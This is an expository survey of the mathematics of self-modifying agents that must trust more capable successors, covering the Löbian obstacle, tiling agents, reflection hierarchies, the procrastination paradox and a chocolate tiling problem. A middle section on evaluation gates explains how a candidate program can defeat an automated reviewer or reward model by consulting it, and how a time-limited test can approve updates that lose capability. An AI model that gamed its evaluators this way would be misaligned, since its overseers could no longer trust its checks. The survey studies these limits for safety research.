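Missing some improvements may be acceptable if the program can be certain of the ones it makes. If the warehouse program rewrites its sorting routine, it can prove that the new routine gives the same results in less time, and it doesn't much matter that other good routines have no such proof. A rewrite of the proof searcher is harder to assess, because its value depends on all the later rewrites the new searcher will approve.

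### Trusting a more capable successor

A program that builds a smarter successor has to reason about it without knowing in detail what it will do. If the program could foresee everything the successor would do, it would have little to gain from building it, except perhaps speed. Similarly, anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play just as well. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who held that nobody can predict in detail what a mind smarter than their own will do.

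*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) makes this a requirement for self-modifying agents. The parent's argument for building the successor must not depend on knowing which pallets the successor will move. The argument may rely on general statements about all of the successor's acts, such as "it never moves a pallet unless it has proved the move safe", which the parent can verify by reading the code that controls the forklifts.

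The paper models self-modification with tiling agents, and the most straightforward way of doing this runs into what the paper calls the Löbian obstacle. The paper is a draft that was refined at two MIRI workshops, the first with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano.

### Deriving the obstacle

Let T be the warehouse program's theory, and let □p mean that T proves p. The goal is that no order goes to the wrong address. For any act b, let s(b) be the sentence "if b is carried out, no order goes to the wrong address". The program may always do nothing.

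1. **The parent's action rule.** The parent carries out b only if T proves s(b).
2. **The successor's rule.** The successor uses the same theory and the same rule. By reading its code, the parent can prove in T that, for every b, if the successor carries out b, then □s(b).
3. **The approval condition.** Switching to the successor is itself an act, so the parent needs a proof in T that switching is safe. It has to prove that, for every b, if the successor carries out b, then s(b).

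To get from □s(b) at the end of the second line to s(b) at the end of the third, the parent needs □s(b) → s(b) for every act b that the successor might carry out. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for acts it already proves safe.

If the successor can choose only among three delivery routes, the parent can prove each route safe and then approve the successor. But the parent has then checked every act itself, which Vingean reflection is meant to avoid. In general, the possible acts include some that T proves unsafe, such as sending every parcel to the same house. If T also proved □s(b) → s(b) for such an act b, T would be inconsistent.

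If the successor is general-purpose, the parent needs self-trust, □q → q, for every sentence q and not only for statements about safety. Suppose a parcel should go to a customer's new address if q is true and to the old one otherwise. Sending it to the new address is then safe exactly when q is true, so the parent must accept □q → q to trust the successor with this act. The same holds for every other sentence, because the successor may have to settle any kind of question before it acts, and the parent doesn't know in advance which ones.

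The Curry sentence for q is provably equivalent to □q → q, so the approval condition requires the parent to believe all its Curry sentences. One of these is Gödel's sentence, which no consistent parent can prove, so a parent that believed them all would believe everything.

For a sound agent, all these sentences are true. The successor would do no harm, and the parent's only problem is that it can't prove this. It can't rule out a situation like w₂ in the three-world model of the Curry sentence, where the successor has a proof that an unsafe act is safe.

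The Löbian obstacle leads an agent to reject a whole class of successors, those that reason as it does and will face questions it has not foreseen. If the agent applied the same test to moving its own code to an identical computer, it would refuse to move. It can approve successors that use certain weaker theories, but in a chain of such successors, each theory is weaker than the one before. This obstacle differs from the Gödel machine's loss of some improvements, which occurs because any agent that demands proofs will miss good updates that have no proof.

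### Does trust require a proof?

The successor is safe whenever T is sound, so the mistake may be to demand a proof. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on LessWrong, argues for this view. A theory's symbols mean nothing until something connects them to the world, and soundness is a fact about that connection. A chess program whose designer forgot the rule for castling can apply its other rules perfectly and still reach false conclusions about a real game. No proof inside its theory could rule out such an error, even if Löb's theorem were false.

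The post compares this to Hume's problem of induction: logic alone can't justify expecting the future to resemble the past, yet people go on reasoning anyway. Any agent that acts on its conclusions must already assume that its reasoning is sound, and the post holds that this assumption belongs outside the agent's theory. The agent can then extend the assumption to proofs by anyone who uses the same theory. The agent should treat the assumption as uncertain, test it against experience, and revise it when it fails.

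Abram Demski, a co-author of *Understanding Trust*, replied in the comments by asking what an agent with this extra assumption would do differently. If L is the agent's theory, adding the axiom "L is sound" gives a stronger theory L′ without causing a contradiction. But L′ does not prove its own soundness, so an agent that reasons in L′ can trust agents that reason in L and still can't trust a copy of itself. Adding "L together with this very assumption is sound" would cover the copy, but it would make the theory inconsistent. If the assumption stays outside the theory and doesn't affect what the agent does, the agent is the one that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described, and it still refuses to switch.

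Demski then distinguished what an agent uses from what it endorses. A cyclist uses knowledge about balance without being able to state it, whereas a physicist can explain why a bicycle stays upright. For a logical agent, Demski calls the axioms and theorems it uses to guide its actions "aliefs" and what it explicitly endorses "beliefs". The simple proof-based agent uses L but can't endorse L as a whole. To rely on another agent, it has to endorse what that agent uses, so it can't rely on an agent like itself, including its own future self.

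The post accepted the theorems but rejected this account of trust, arguing that people trust their own reasoning, so a definition that forbids this must be wrong. It proposed that agent A trusts agent B if A is prepared to use what B proves in L, whatever else B may assume. Two agents can trust each other in this sense without either having a stronger theory.

This proposal covers a successor that hands over finished proofs and waits. Löb's theorem is no obstacle there, since the parent can check each proof line by line. Demski was concerned about a successor that acts by itself. If it may act only on proofs in L while the parent uses something stronger, the parent has made its successor less capable, which Demski compared to a lobotomy. If the parent may also act only on proofs in L, it has no proof in L that handing over control is safe. Making a successor act as promised was, in the author's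 view, a separate problem that belongs to AI alignment in general.

Near the end of the thread, Demski wrote that he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, since the original paper says only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present one. He still did not understand the alternative, and no one in the thread produced a design for an agent that uses it.

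His concession does not affect the derivation, which holds however one defines trust between agents. The derivation does depend on an action rule that requires a proof, and a designer who believes that T is sound can change that rule, for instance by adding the clause "or switch to any program with exactly the same theory and rule as yours". The program can recognise such a successor by comparing code, and the clause creates no inconsistency because it adds no axiom to T. If T is sound, every program in the resulting chain is safe, and to this extent the objection is right that soundness is enough.

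But the program now approves a successor because of its form, without concluding anything about whether it serves the goal. It can't apply the clause to a successor with a better logic or a slightly different rule, which are the kinds of successors self-improvement is supposed to produce. Demski suggested that the post might be recommending something more radical, in which logic is a tool and some other system, perhaps one trained by reinforcement learning, decides when to use it. He thought this was a legitimate response, but not one that would satisfy people who want to use logic to describe or design the decision-making itself.

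### An update that is good if rejected

An agent that replaces proofs with another automatic test faces a different barrier. Moser and colleagues call such a test a gate. A gate takes the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and always finishes by accepting or rejecting q. It could be a suite of tests, an automated reviewer, or a reward model (a program trained to score outputs). They call a gate sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

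For simplicity, let a program score 1 if it halts on input 0 with output 1, and 0 otherwise. The paper's first theorem is that no gate is both sound and complete for this score. Let p be a program that outputs 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that applies the gate to p and its own text, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, the same as p, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement and is incomplete.

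This q is the counterpart of Gödel's sentence, with "the gate accepts" in place of "the theory proves". A sound gate has to reject q, and q is an improvement because the gate rejects it. Similarly, a sound theory can't prove Gödel's sentence, which is true because the theory can't prove it.

The result also holds for any other score that depends only on what a program does, not on how its text is written, provided some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to Rice's theorem (1953), by which no procedure can decide any nontrivial property of what programs do, and they claim no new techniques in computability theory. Their proof adds to Rice's theorem an explicit program that defeats a given gate by consulting it. They take this as a model of AI systems that learn to satisfy an evaluator instead of doing the task.

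A weaker requirement is that a searcher find one improvement in a list of proposals, without judging them all. The searcher may read the code that generates the list. It must return an improvement if the list contains one, and it may return only programs from the list. The second theorem shows that no searcher can do this for every generator. Consider a generator that proposes a program q first and then proposes p forever. When q runs, it applies the searcher to this generator, outputs 0 if the searcher returns q, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns q, then q is not an improvement. If it does not return q, then q is an improvement and the searcher should have returned one, but the only other program on the list is p, which is not an improvement.

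Moser and colleagues consider several ways around these theorems:

- **Random gates.** A gate might toss coins and be wrong with probability at most 1/3. If it finishes on every sequence of tosses, a deterministic program can simulate all the sequences, calculate the probability of acceptance, and accept when it is at least 1/2. This program would be a sound and complete gate, which the first theorem rules out.
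- **Secret gates.** Hiding the gate's code can stop a particular proposer from constructing q, but q still exists. A proposer that sees many decisions may also learn to predict the gate.
- **Gates with memory.** For each state the gate can be in, some candidate defeats it in that state.
- **Human review.** The theorems apply only to computable procedures that always finish, so they leave open what a gate that consults a person could do.

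This barrier and the Löbian obstacle both rest on self-reference, but they affect different successors. The program q is built to defeat the gate, and a cautious gate can reject it and remain sound. Even a gate that rejects every update is sound, though useless, so the theorem rules out only the combination of soundness and completeness. The Löbian obstacle arises even when the successor isn't built to defeat the parent's check. The parent and the successor have the same theory, goal and rule, and the parent doesn't require completeness, since it is willing to miss some improvements. A designer with a stronger theory can prove that the parent's successor is safe, but a more powerful gate doesn't avoid the first barrier, because every gate has its own program q.

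### What time limits change

In practice, tests have time limits. Suppose the score counts only what a program does within N steps, and the searcher considers a fixed number of proposed programs, each of which must appear within a limited time. The searcher can then run each one for N steps and return the first that beats the current program. Moser and colleagues prove in their third theorem that this method is sound and that it finds an improvement in the time-limited score whenever one is available within the limits. The limits can vary, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance.

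The program q no longer causes trouble, because it would have to run the searcher inside itself. The searcher runs each candidate for N steps, so it takes more than N steps in total, and q can't finish in time and scores 0. According to Moser and colleagues, a Lean 4 formalisation of all three theorems accompanies the paper. The formalisation does not cover the result about random gates or the next one, about repeated updates.

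The time-limited score can rise while the true score falls. Take six tasks, and a series of programs that solve some of them quickly, some too slowly for the time limit, and some not at all:

| Program | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Not solved | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

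Each update makes one slow solution fast and loses another. The gate accepts all three updates because the slow solutions exceed its time limit and so don't count in its evaluation. By the end, the agent can do half of what it could do at the start. No program in the series refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with one. They give the same warning about automated research systems in which one language model proposes ideas and code and another reviews the results, though they do not claim that any particular system is broken.

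Time limits help less with the Löbian obstacle. For any fixed N and any sentence q, T proves "if q has a proof of at most N symbols, then q". There are only finitely many candidate proofs of that length, and checking them in T either yields a proof of q or shows that none exists, which makes the conditional trivially true. The warehouse program could therefore approve a copy that acts only on proofs of at most N symbols. But if the program establishes the conditional by checking all the candidates, it does the copy's search in advance, which Vingean reflection was meant to avoid. A single statement covering every N would make this search unnecessary, but that statement is equivalent to □q → q.

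## Trusting a successor through weaker or parametrised theories

A program that reasons in a theory T can't approve a successor that reasons in T, but it can approve one that reasons in a weaker theory if T has axioms stating that everything the weaker theory proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out such axioms, because the two theories are different.

### Counting down

Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Each later theory adds trust in the one before it. Tₙ₊₁ has all the axioms of Tₙ and also, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

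∀x (□ₙφ(x) → φ(x)),

where □ₙ means "Tₙ proves". Peano arithmetic is sound, so the new axioms of T₁ are true and T₁ is sound too. The same reasoning applies to T₂ and every theory after it.

Suppose the warehouse program starts with T₃ and writes a successor that acts only on proofs in T₂. The program proves from the successor's code that every act the successor carries out has a T₂ proof of safety. The axioms of T₃ then imply that these acts are safe, so the program switches to the successor. The T₂ program can approve a T₁ program in the same way, and the T₁ program can approve a T₀ program. After these three rewrites, the T₀ program has no axiom about trusting any theory, so it can approve only successors whose acts it can check one by one.

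The last program can also prove fewer theorems than the first. In the hydra game, a hydra is a finite tree whose outermost tips are its heads. Whenever a player cuts off a head, the hydra grows new copies of the part of the tree around the cut. The player eventually wins, whichever heads she chooses. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. It can also prove that it has a proof for each height. T₁ can infer from this that the result is true for every height, so it proves the general statement. A T₁ program that hands over to a T₀ program therefore leaves a successor that cannot prove that the player always wins.

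Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study the same hierarchy with standard set theory (ZFC) as T₀, where an agent that starts at T₇ gets seven rewrites. Their agents have a fallback policy, such as "do nothing", and a suggester that may be clever but that the designer doesn't fully trust. The suggester proposes an act together with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent carries out the act only if a verifier finds the proof valid. A designer who believes the theory is sound can conclude that the agent does at least as well as its fallback. To apply the same argument to a successor with the same design, the agent must trust the theory the successor uses to check proofs. If the successor used the agent's own theory and the agent trusted it, Löb's theorem would let the agent prove that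 every act is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make that fallback the worst possible policy.

In this model, an agent that leaves its code alone is rewriting itself into an identical agent. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this is a problem for the Gödel machine, whose fallback is to continue unchanged. The machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, its future self could accept a proof in favour of any act, including the best possible one. The machine therefore can't prove that any particular act is strictly better than continuing unchanged.

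Adding more levels makes the chain of successors longer but not infinite. A theory T_ω that contains the axioms of every Tₙ trusts all of them, but a T_ω program must pick a particular n for its successor. If it picks a million, a million more rewrites can follow. Logicians number the levels beyond T_ω with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. A program can therefore make only finitely many rewrites, even if it starts so high that its designer can't say in advance how many.

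### A chain with no bottom

The numbers can instead go up, with T₀ trusting T₁, T₁ trusting T₂, and so on, so the chain has no last program. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof that exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, although it looks circular because each theory refers to the next.

These theories are inconsistent. Raising every index in a T₀ proof by one turns it into a T₁ proof. T₀ can verify that this always works, so it proves that T₁ proves everything T₀ proves. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it also trusts itself about every sentence, and by Löb's theorem it proves every sentence.

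Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked this argument by having Tₙ trust Tₙ₊₁ only if ψ(n) is true, where ψ(n) is the statement that n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Peano arithmetic can check ψ(n) for any particular n, so each theory does trust the next. But it can't prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, since that would prove that ZFC is consistent, so the step that raises every index no longer works in general. These theories are consistent if ZFC is, but they are not sound. T₀ proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, roughly because the old argument would work again if ψ(n) held for every n, and T₀ therefore proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

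Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, avoids the false theorems by asking for less trust. The note describes work with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Each theory adds a single axiom to Peano arithmetic:

Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent).

Each Tₙ proves ψ(n), and therefore also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. To show that the theories are consistent, suppose that ZFC is inconsistent and that the smallest code of a contradiction is 3. Then ψ(3) is false, and the extra axiom of T₃ adds nothing, so T₃ is equivalent to Peano arithmetic. T₂ is equivalent to Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. T₁ adds the consistency of T₂ to Peano arithmetic, and T₀ adds the consistency of T₁. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, and the same argument works in ZFC with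 any number in place of 3. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".

Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could verify the contradiction and would therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The consistency of the other theories follows by induction, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent. Each extra axiom is therefore true, and all the theories are sound.

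A Π₁ sentence states that every number has some property that a computer can check. "No order ever goes to the wrong address" has this form if the program can calculate what happens each day. If a Π₁ sentence is false, some number is a counterexample, and Peano arithmetic can prove this by calculation. Tₙ₊₁ would then be inconsistent if it also proved the sentence. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it also proves that any Π₁ sentence provable in Tₙ₊₁ is true. A warehouse program with a Π₁ goal can therefore approve an endless chain of successors.

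The successors also keep most of their mathematical strength. Each Tₙ proves everything Tₙ₊₁ does and slightly more, but proof theorists measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever. Fallenstein notes that all the theories from some point on therefore have the same ordinal.

### Which endless chains are possible

Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an infinite sequence of theories that each prove the next one consistent. Each theory must have axioms that a program can list. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently answered him, and Łełyk and Walsh (2025) state the answer in two parts in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*.

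- There is a computable sequence of sound extensions of Peano arithmetic in which each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.
- No program lists a sequence of consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic for which Peano arithmetic proves the general statement "for every n, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

Fallenstein's sequence is an example of the first part. It doesn't conflict with the second, because proving the general statement in Peano arithmetic would require assuming that ZFC is consistent. Anyone who believes that ZFC is consistent can see that the whole chain works, but each program can verify only its own link.

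Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, consider stronger kinds of trust. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", and a Π₃ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z ...", where a computer can check what follows for given numbers. They work with elementary arithmetic, a weak theory with addition, multiplication and exponentiation, and show that the two kinds of sentence give opposite results:

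- There is a computable sequence of extensions of elementary arithmetic in which every theory's Π₂ theorems are true and each theory proves this about the next.
- No program lists a sequence of extensions of elementary arithmetic in which the first theory's Π₃ theorems are true and each theory proves this about the next.

The impossibility proof starts by supposing that the sentence D, "some program lists such a sequence", is true. Once T₀ is removed from the list, "every remaining theory proves that the next one's Π₃ theorems are true" is a true Π₂ sentence. A theory whose Π₃ theorems are all true is consistent with every true Π₂ sentence, so T₀ is consistent with this one. T₀ also proves that the Π₃ theorems of T₁ are true. T₀ is therefore consistent with the claim that the shortened list is such a sequence, and that claim implies D. This reasoning can be carried out in elementary arithmetic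 plus D, which therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, so D is false.

"From some day on, no order is late" is the negation of a Π₂ sentence, and trust in sentences of this form is equivalent to trust in Π₃ sentences. Full trust would include sentences like this one, so no program can generate an endless chain of sound theories that each trust the next about every arithmetical sentence. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theories give full trust, so they are unsound. The logician Albert Visser constructed a similar sequence, also using a condition about contradictions in set theory. Its theories are all consistent, and each trusts the next about all arithmetical sentences, but they also prove falsehoods.

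Pakhomov and Walsh study trust in a still larger class of sentences, the Π¹₁ sentences, each of which says that every set of numbers has some property definable in arithmetic. They consider theories that extend ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers, and whose Π¹₁ theorems are all true. They prove that no infinite sequence of such theories has each theory proving that the next one's Π¹₁ theorems are true, even if no program can generate the sequence. Every such theory therefore has a "reflection rank", an ordinal that measures how far one can descend from it in this way. ACA₀ has rank 0, and adding the statement that the theory's Π¹₁ theorems are true α times gives a theory of rank α. For theories that extend a slightly stronger base theory, the rank equals the ordinal that proof theorists already use to measure strength.

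| What each theory proves about the next | Theories | Endless chain? |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent. | Sound extensions of Peano arithmetic | Yes |
| It is consistent, and Peano arithmetic proves this for the whole chain. | Consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic | No computable chain |
| Its Π₂ theorems are true. | Extensions of elementary arithmetic with true Π₂ theorems | Yes |
| Its Π₃ theorems are true. | Extensions of elementary arithmetic, the first with true Π₃ theorems | No computable chain |
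| Its Π¹₁ theorems are true. | Extensions of ACA₀ with true Π¹₁ theorems | No chain at all |
| All its arithmetical theorems are true. | Consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, possibly with false theorems | Yes |

Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov asked whether the Π₃ result still holds for sequences that are more complicated than any program can generate. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how complicated the sequence is and how the theories describe it. Some descriptions allow endless chains. But a self-modifying program has to compute its successor's theory to write the successor, so the computable case is the important one for such programs.

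### The procrastination paradox

An endless chain can fail even when every program in it has a proof that its goal will be met. Yudkowsky described the problem in a technical report of 2013, and Fallenstein and Soares give it a formal version. An agent wants a button to be pressed but doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation the next day, with the same code. It presses unless it can prove that waiting is just as good. It reasons as follows:

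1. Suppose I wait today.
2. Tomorrow I will either press the button or wait again.
3. If I press it, the button gets pressed.
4. If I wait, I will have proved that the button gets pressed eventually.
5. What I prove is true, so the button gets pressed eventually.
6. Either way the button gets pressed, so I can wait today.

The agent waits. The next day it goes through the same argument and waits again, so it never presses the button.

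The mistake is in line 5, which uses self-trust about q (□q → q), where q is "the button is pressed at some time". By Löb's theorem, an agent that accepts even this one instance can prove q. If it then never presses the button, q is false, so its theory is unsound. The theory may still be consistent, because no finite number of days of waiting refutes q.

An agent that reasons in ZFC can't use line 5, so it fails to prove that waiting is acceptable and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox, and they warn that any method of avoiding the obstacle may bring the paradox back.

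The procrastination paradox doesn't return in the descending hierarchy. A T₃ program can wait because it trusts its T₂ successor, and the T₂ and T₁ programs can wait for the same reason. But the T₀ program has no successor it trusts, so it presses the button. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless chain, every program can wait. Each wrongly believes that some number codes a contradiction in ZFC, so each can expect a later program to reach that number, lose its trust and press the button.

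Pakhomov and Walsh's chain for Π₂ sentences avoids this problem, even though trust in Π₂ sentences includes trust in sentences like q, because no theory in the chain proves a false sentence of this form. If every program waited because it had proved that waiting was acceptable, the first program's theory would prove q even though q was false. So the programs can't all justify handing the task on, and the chain protects the goal only because at least one of them fails to find the required proof and therefore presses the button.

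The paradox threatens "eventually" goals because they can fail without failing on any particular day. Each agent can leave the task to the next, and no agent has the last chance to do it. If an "always" goal fails, it fails on a particular day, and Peano arithmetic can then prove the failure by calculation, so trusting a successor's consistency is enough for these goals. It isn't enough for the goal that someone eventually presses the button, because a consistent theory can prove that someone will press it even when nobody will.

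"Always" goals are not enough to run a warehouse, though, because a program that never ships anything also never sends an order to the wrong address. Fallenstein and Soares add an incentive to act by discounting rewards over time. Let γₜ be the weight of day t, where the weights have a finite sum, and let each day's reward lie between 0 and 1. The agent wants to prove that its proposed act earns at least as much in total as the fallback. This holds exactly when, for all M and N,

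(reward from the act through day M) + (sum of the weights after day M) ≥ (reward from the fallback through day N).

All the rewards are discounted, and the sum on the left is the most reward the act could still bring after day M. If a computer can calculate the rewards and weights exactly, it can check the inequality for any given M and N, so the whole statement is Π₁ and the endless chain of sound theories applies to it.

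Discounting also rules out endless delay. Suppose pressing the button earns 1 today, 1/2 tomorrow and 1/4 the day after. Within two days of waiting, the most the agent can still earn falls below 1, which refutes the claim that waiting is as good as pressing the button today. But an agent that doesn't care when the button is pressed has a different goal, and discounting changes that goal to make it manageable.

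### An unknown number of steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed a way for parent and successor to use the same theory, which they called parametric polymorphism. Add to Peano arithmetic a new symbol κ for a number whose value the theory doesn't specify. Call the resulting theory P, and let □ mean "P proves". For every formula φ(κ), P has the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)).

If κ is positive and P proves a statement about κ, then the same statement is true of κ − 1. P can't prove that κ is positive, because applying this principle to 0 = 1 would then let P prove its own consistency.

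The warehouse program's goal is now that no order goes to the wrong address during the κ days that start today. It considers a successor that takes over tomorrow and acts only on proofs in P that the κ days starting tomorrow will be error-free. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove. If κ is positive, the axiom implies that the κ − 1 days starting tomorrow will be error-free. The parent can check today's acts itself, which brings the total to κ days. So the parent approves the successor, which can approve its own successor in the same way.

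We can show by induction that the axioms are true for every value of κ. When κ = 0, they are trivially true, because they only apply when κ is positive. If they are all true when κ = n, then everything P proves is also true when κ = n. So if P proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true, which is what the axiom requires when κ = n + 1. Everything P proves is therefore true for every value of κ. If the program proves that the next κ days will be free of errors, the designer can conclude that this holds for any number of days, and so that no order will ever go to the wrong address, but the program can't draw this conclusion from its own proof.

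A comment in the discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that the agents never learn anything about κ, so no program late in the chain discovers that κ has run out, and each agent can always approve another like itself. The value of κ falls by one in the parent's reasoning about its successor, but the successor starts again with an unspecified κ.

The method is odd in that κ doesn't stand for anything in the warehouse, and it is unclear what it would mean for the program to believe a sentence about it. The designer must also restate every goal in terms of κ. The program can't use the axiom to show that a successor will avoid errors forever, or even for the next seven days, because κ might be less than seven.

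This uncertainty prevents procrastination. Suppose the goal is that if κ is positive, someone presses the button within κ days. If the program waits and κ is 1, the successor's proof covers zero days and doesn't guarantee that anyone will press the button. The program can't rule out that κ is 1, so it has to press the button now.

### Trust inside a theorem prover

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar developed a related method, model polymorphism, in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They worked in HOL4, a program for writing proofs in higher-order logic, whose small trusted core checks every step. Their basic principle has the form "if φ is provable, then φ". Löb's theorem prevents HOL4 from proving this for every φ without further assumptions, so they assume there is a large cardinal, an infinite number so big that standard set theory can't prove it exists.

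With this assumption, they construct a model of higher-order logic inside HOL4. For a given sentence φ, their software produces a proof that φ means the same thing inside the model as outside it. Since higher-order logic is sound, if φ is provable, then φ is true in the model, and therefore φ is true. This principle doesn't give self-trust, because it covers only proofs that don't use the large cardinal.

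One large cardinal justifies one act of trust, much as T₁ can trust T₀ but not itself. For chains of successors, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. The number of cardinals available then plays a similar role to κ, because a parent that assumes one more cardinal than its successor can build a model in which the successor's assumptions are true. They implemented the step from "provable" to "true" and its extension to the hierarchy, but not a working program that rewrites itself. Relying on the method also requires accepting that the large cardinals exist, which ZFC cannot prove.

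### Assertible instead of true

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) keeps a single theory but changes what the agent concludes from a proof. Weaver adds to Peano arithmetic a predicate for being assertible, which roughly means that there is a good justification for saying something. The theory assumes that if p holds, then p is assertible, but not the converse. It also doesn't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. Such a theory can verify that everything it proves is assertible, and in this sense it verifies its own soundness.

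Let L be equivalent to ¬As(L), "this sentence is not assertible". If L holds, it is assertible, but by definition it is also not assertible. So L is false, which means ¬¬As(L). In classical logic, As(L) would follow, and the theory would have to treat a contradiction as assertible. Weaver's theory doesn't allow the inference from ¬¬As(L) to As(L). It proves only that if L were assertible, a contradiction would be assertible too.

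For the warehouse program, this gives only "the successor's acts are assertibly safe", but the approval condition requires "the successor's acts are safe". The designer can't close the gap by adding As(p) → p as an axiom for every p. The theory already proves that whatever it proves is assertible, so with these axioms it would also prove that whatever it proves is true, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent.

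The designer could instead let both programs act on proofs of assertible safety. If the successor carries out an act, it has proved that the act is assertibly safe, so the parent can conclude only that it is assertible that the act is assertibly safe. To approve the successor, the parent needs a principle that reduces this to assertible safety. But with that principle, the button argument works again. The agent that waits tomorrow will have proved that it is assertible that the button gets pressed, so this is assertible today too. Every agent can then wait, even though nobody ever presses the button.

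## Safety and cooperation conditions defined by fixed points

A designer who wants an endless chain of successors can also keep the theory unchanged and change what the parent has to prove about its successors. In *Working through a small tiling result*, James Payor (2025) does this for a toy problem about chocolate. His safety condition refers to its own provability, and a program can prove that an exact copy of itself meets it. The same kind of self-reference lets programs that read each other's code cooperate, and in that case Löb's theorem helps them.

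### The chocolate problem

A program has to decide whether to take some chocolate and whether to accept as its successor another program, Y, whose source code it can read. Payor took the problem from Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it online). The program should take the chocolate and accept many different successors, but every program in every line of successors must also take the chocolate.

Payor calls a program X good if every finite line of successors that starts with X consists only of programs that take the chocolate. It follows that

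> good(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and every successor that X accepts is good.

This equivalence could not replace the definition. For a program X that takes the chocolate and accepts only itself, the equivalence reduces to "X is good if and only if X is good", which is true whether or not X is good.

Let T be a theory, and let □ mean "T proves". Payor's original bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves good(Y). If T is sound, every successor the bot accepts is good, so the bot is good as well. But to accept a copy of itself, it needs a proof of this in T. Because the bot takes the chocolate, the equivalence gives

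> good(Bot) ↔ for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y).

The right side is the self-trust condition that if T proves a program good, then the program is good. It applies to every program, including a program R that refuses chocolate. T proves that R is not good, so for R the condition amounts to □⊥ → ⊥. In this small instance of the Löbian obstacle, the bot therefore accepts its copy only if T proves its own consistency, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove everything.

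### A condition that the copy meets

Payor suspects that the trouble comes from asking a single proof, which has some fixed length, to cover all future proofs of any length. He therefore asks only that whenever a new successor comes along, there will be a proof at that time that it is safe. He builds this into a new definition of "good". To keep the two definitions apart, call a program that meets the new one "certified":

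> certified(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, □certified(Y).

On the right side, "certified" occurs only inside □, so the diagonal lemma supplies a formula that satisfies the equivalence. The revised bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves certified(Y). For this bot the definition becomes

> certified(Bot) ↔ for every Y, □certified(Y) → □certified(Y).

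The right side is a tautology, so T proves certified(Bot), and the revised bot accepts its copy. Payor notes that a commenter called Giles had suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

Löb's theorem makes all solutions of an equation of this kind equivalent. A reader of the post had objected that there are usually infinitely many solutions, so the bot would trust its exact copies but not programs that use a different solution, but withdrew the objection because of this equivalence. The uniqueness theorem for GL doesn't cover this case directly, since the definition contains a quantifier, but a similar argument works. Suppose F and G both satisfy the equation, and let E be the statement that F and G hold of the same programs. If T proves E, then for every Y, T proves F(Y) exactly when it proves G(Y). The right sides of the equation for F and G then agree, so E is true. This reasoning can be formalized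 in T, so T proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E.

The revised bot also accepts every successor that the original bot accepts. Let S be the statement that whenever T proves a program good, T also proves it certified. To prove S by Löb's theorem, we may assume that T proves S. Suppose T proves good(X), and therefore proves that X takes the chocolate. If X accepts some Y, running X gives a proof in T that it does, and combining this with the proof of good(X) gives a proof of good(Y). This argument can be carried out in T, and because T proves S, T also proves that certified(Y) is provable whenever X accepts Y. So T proves certified(X), as S requires. S is also exactly the condition for the original bot to be certified, so the revised bot accepts the original bot as a successor.

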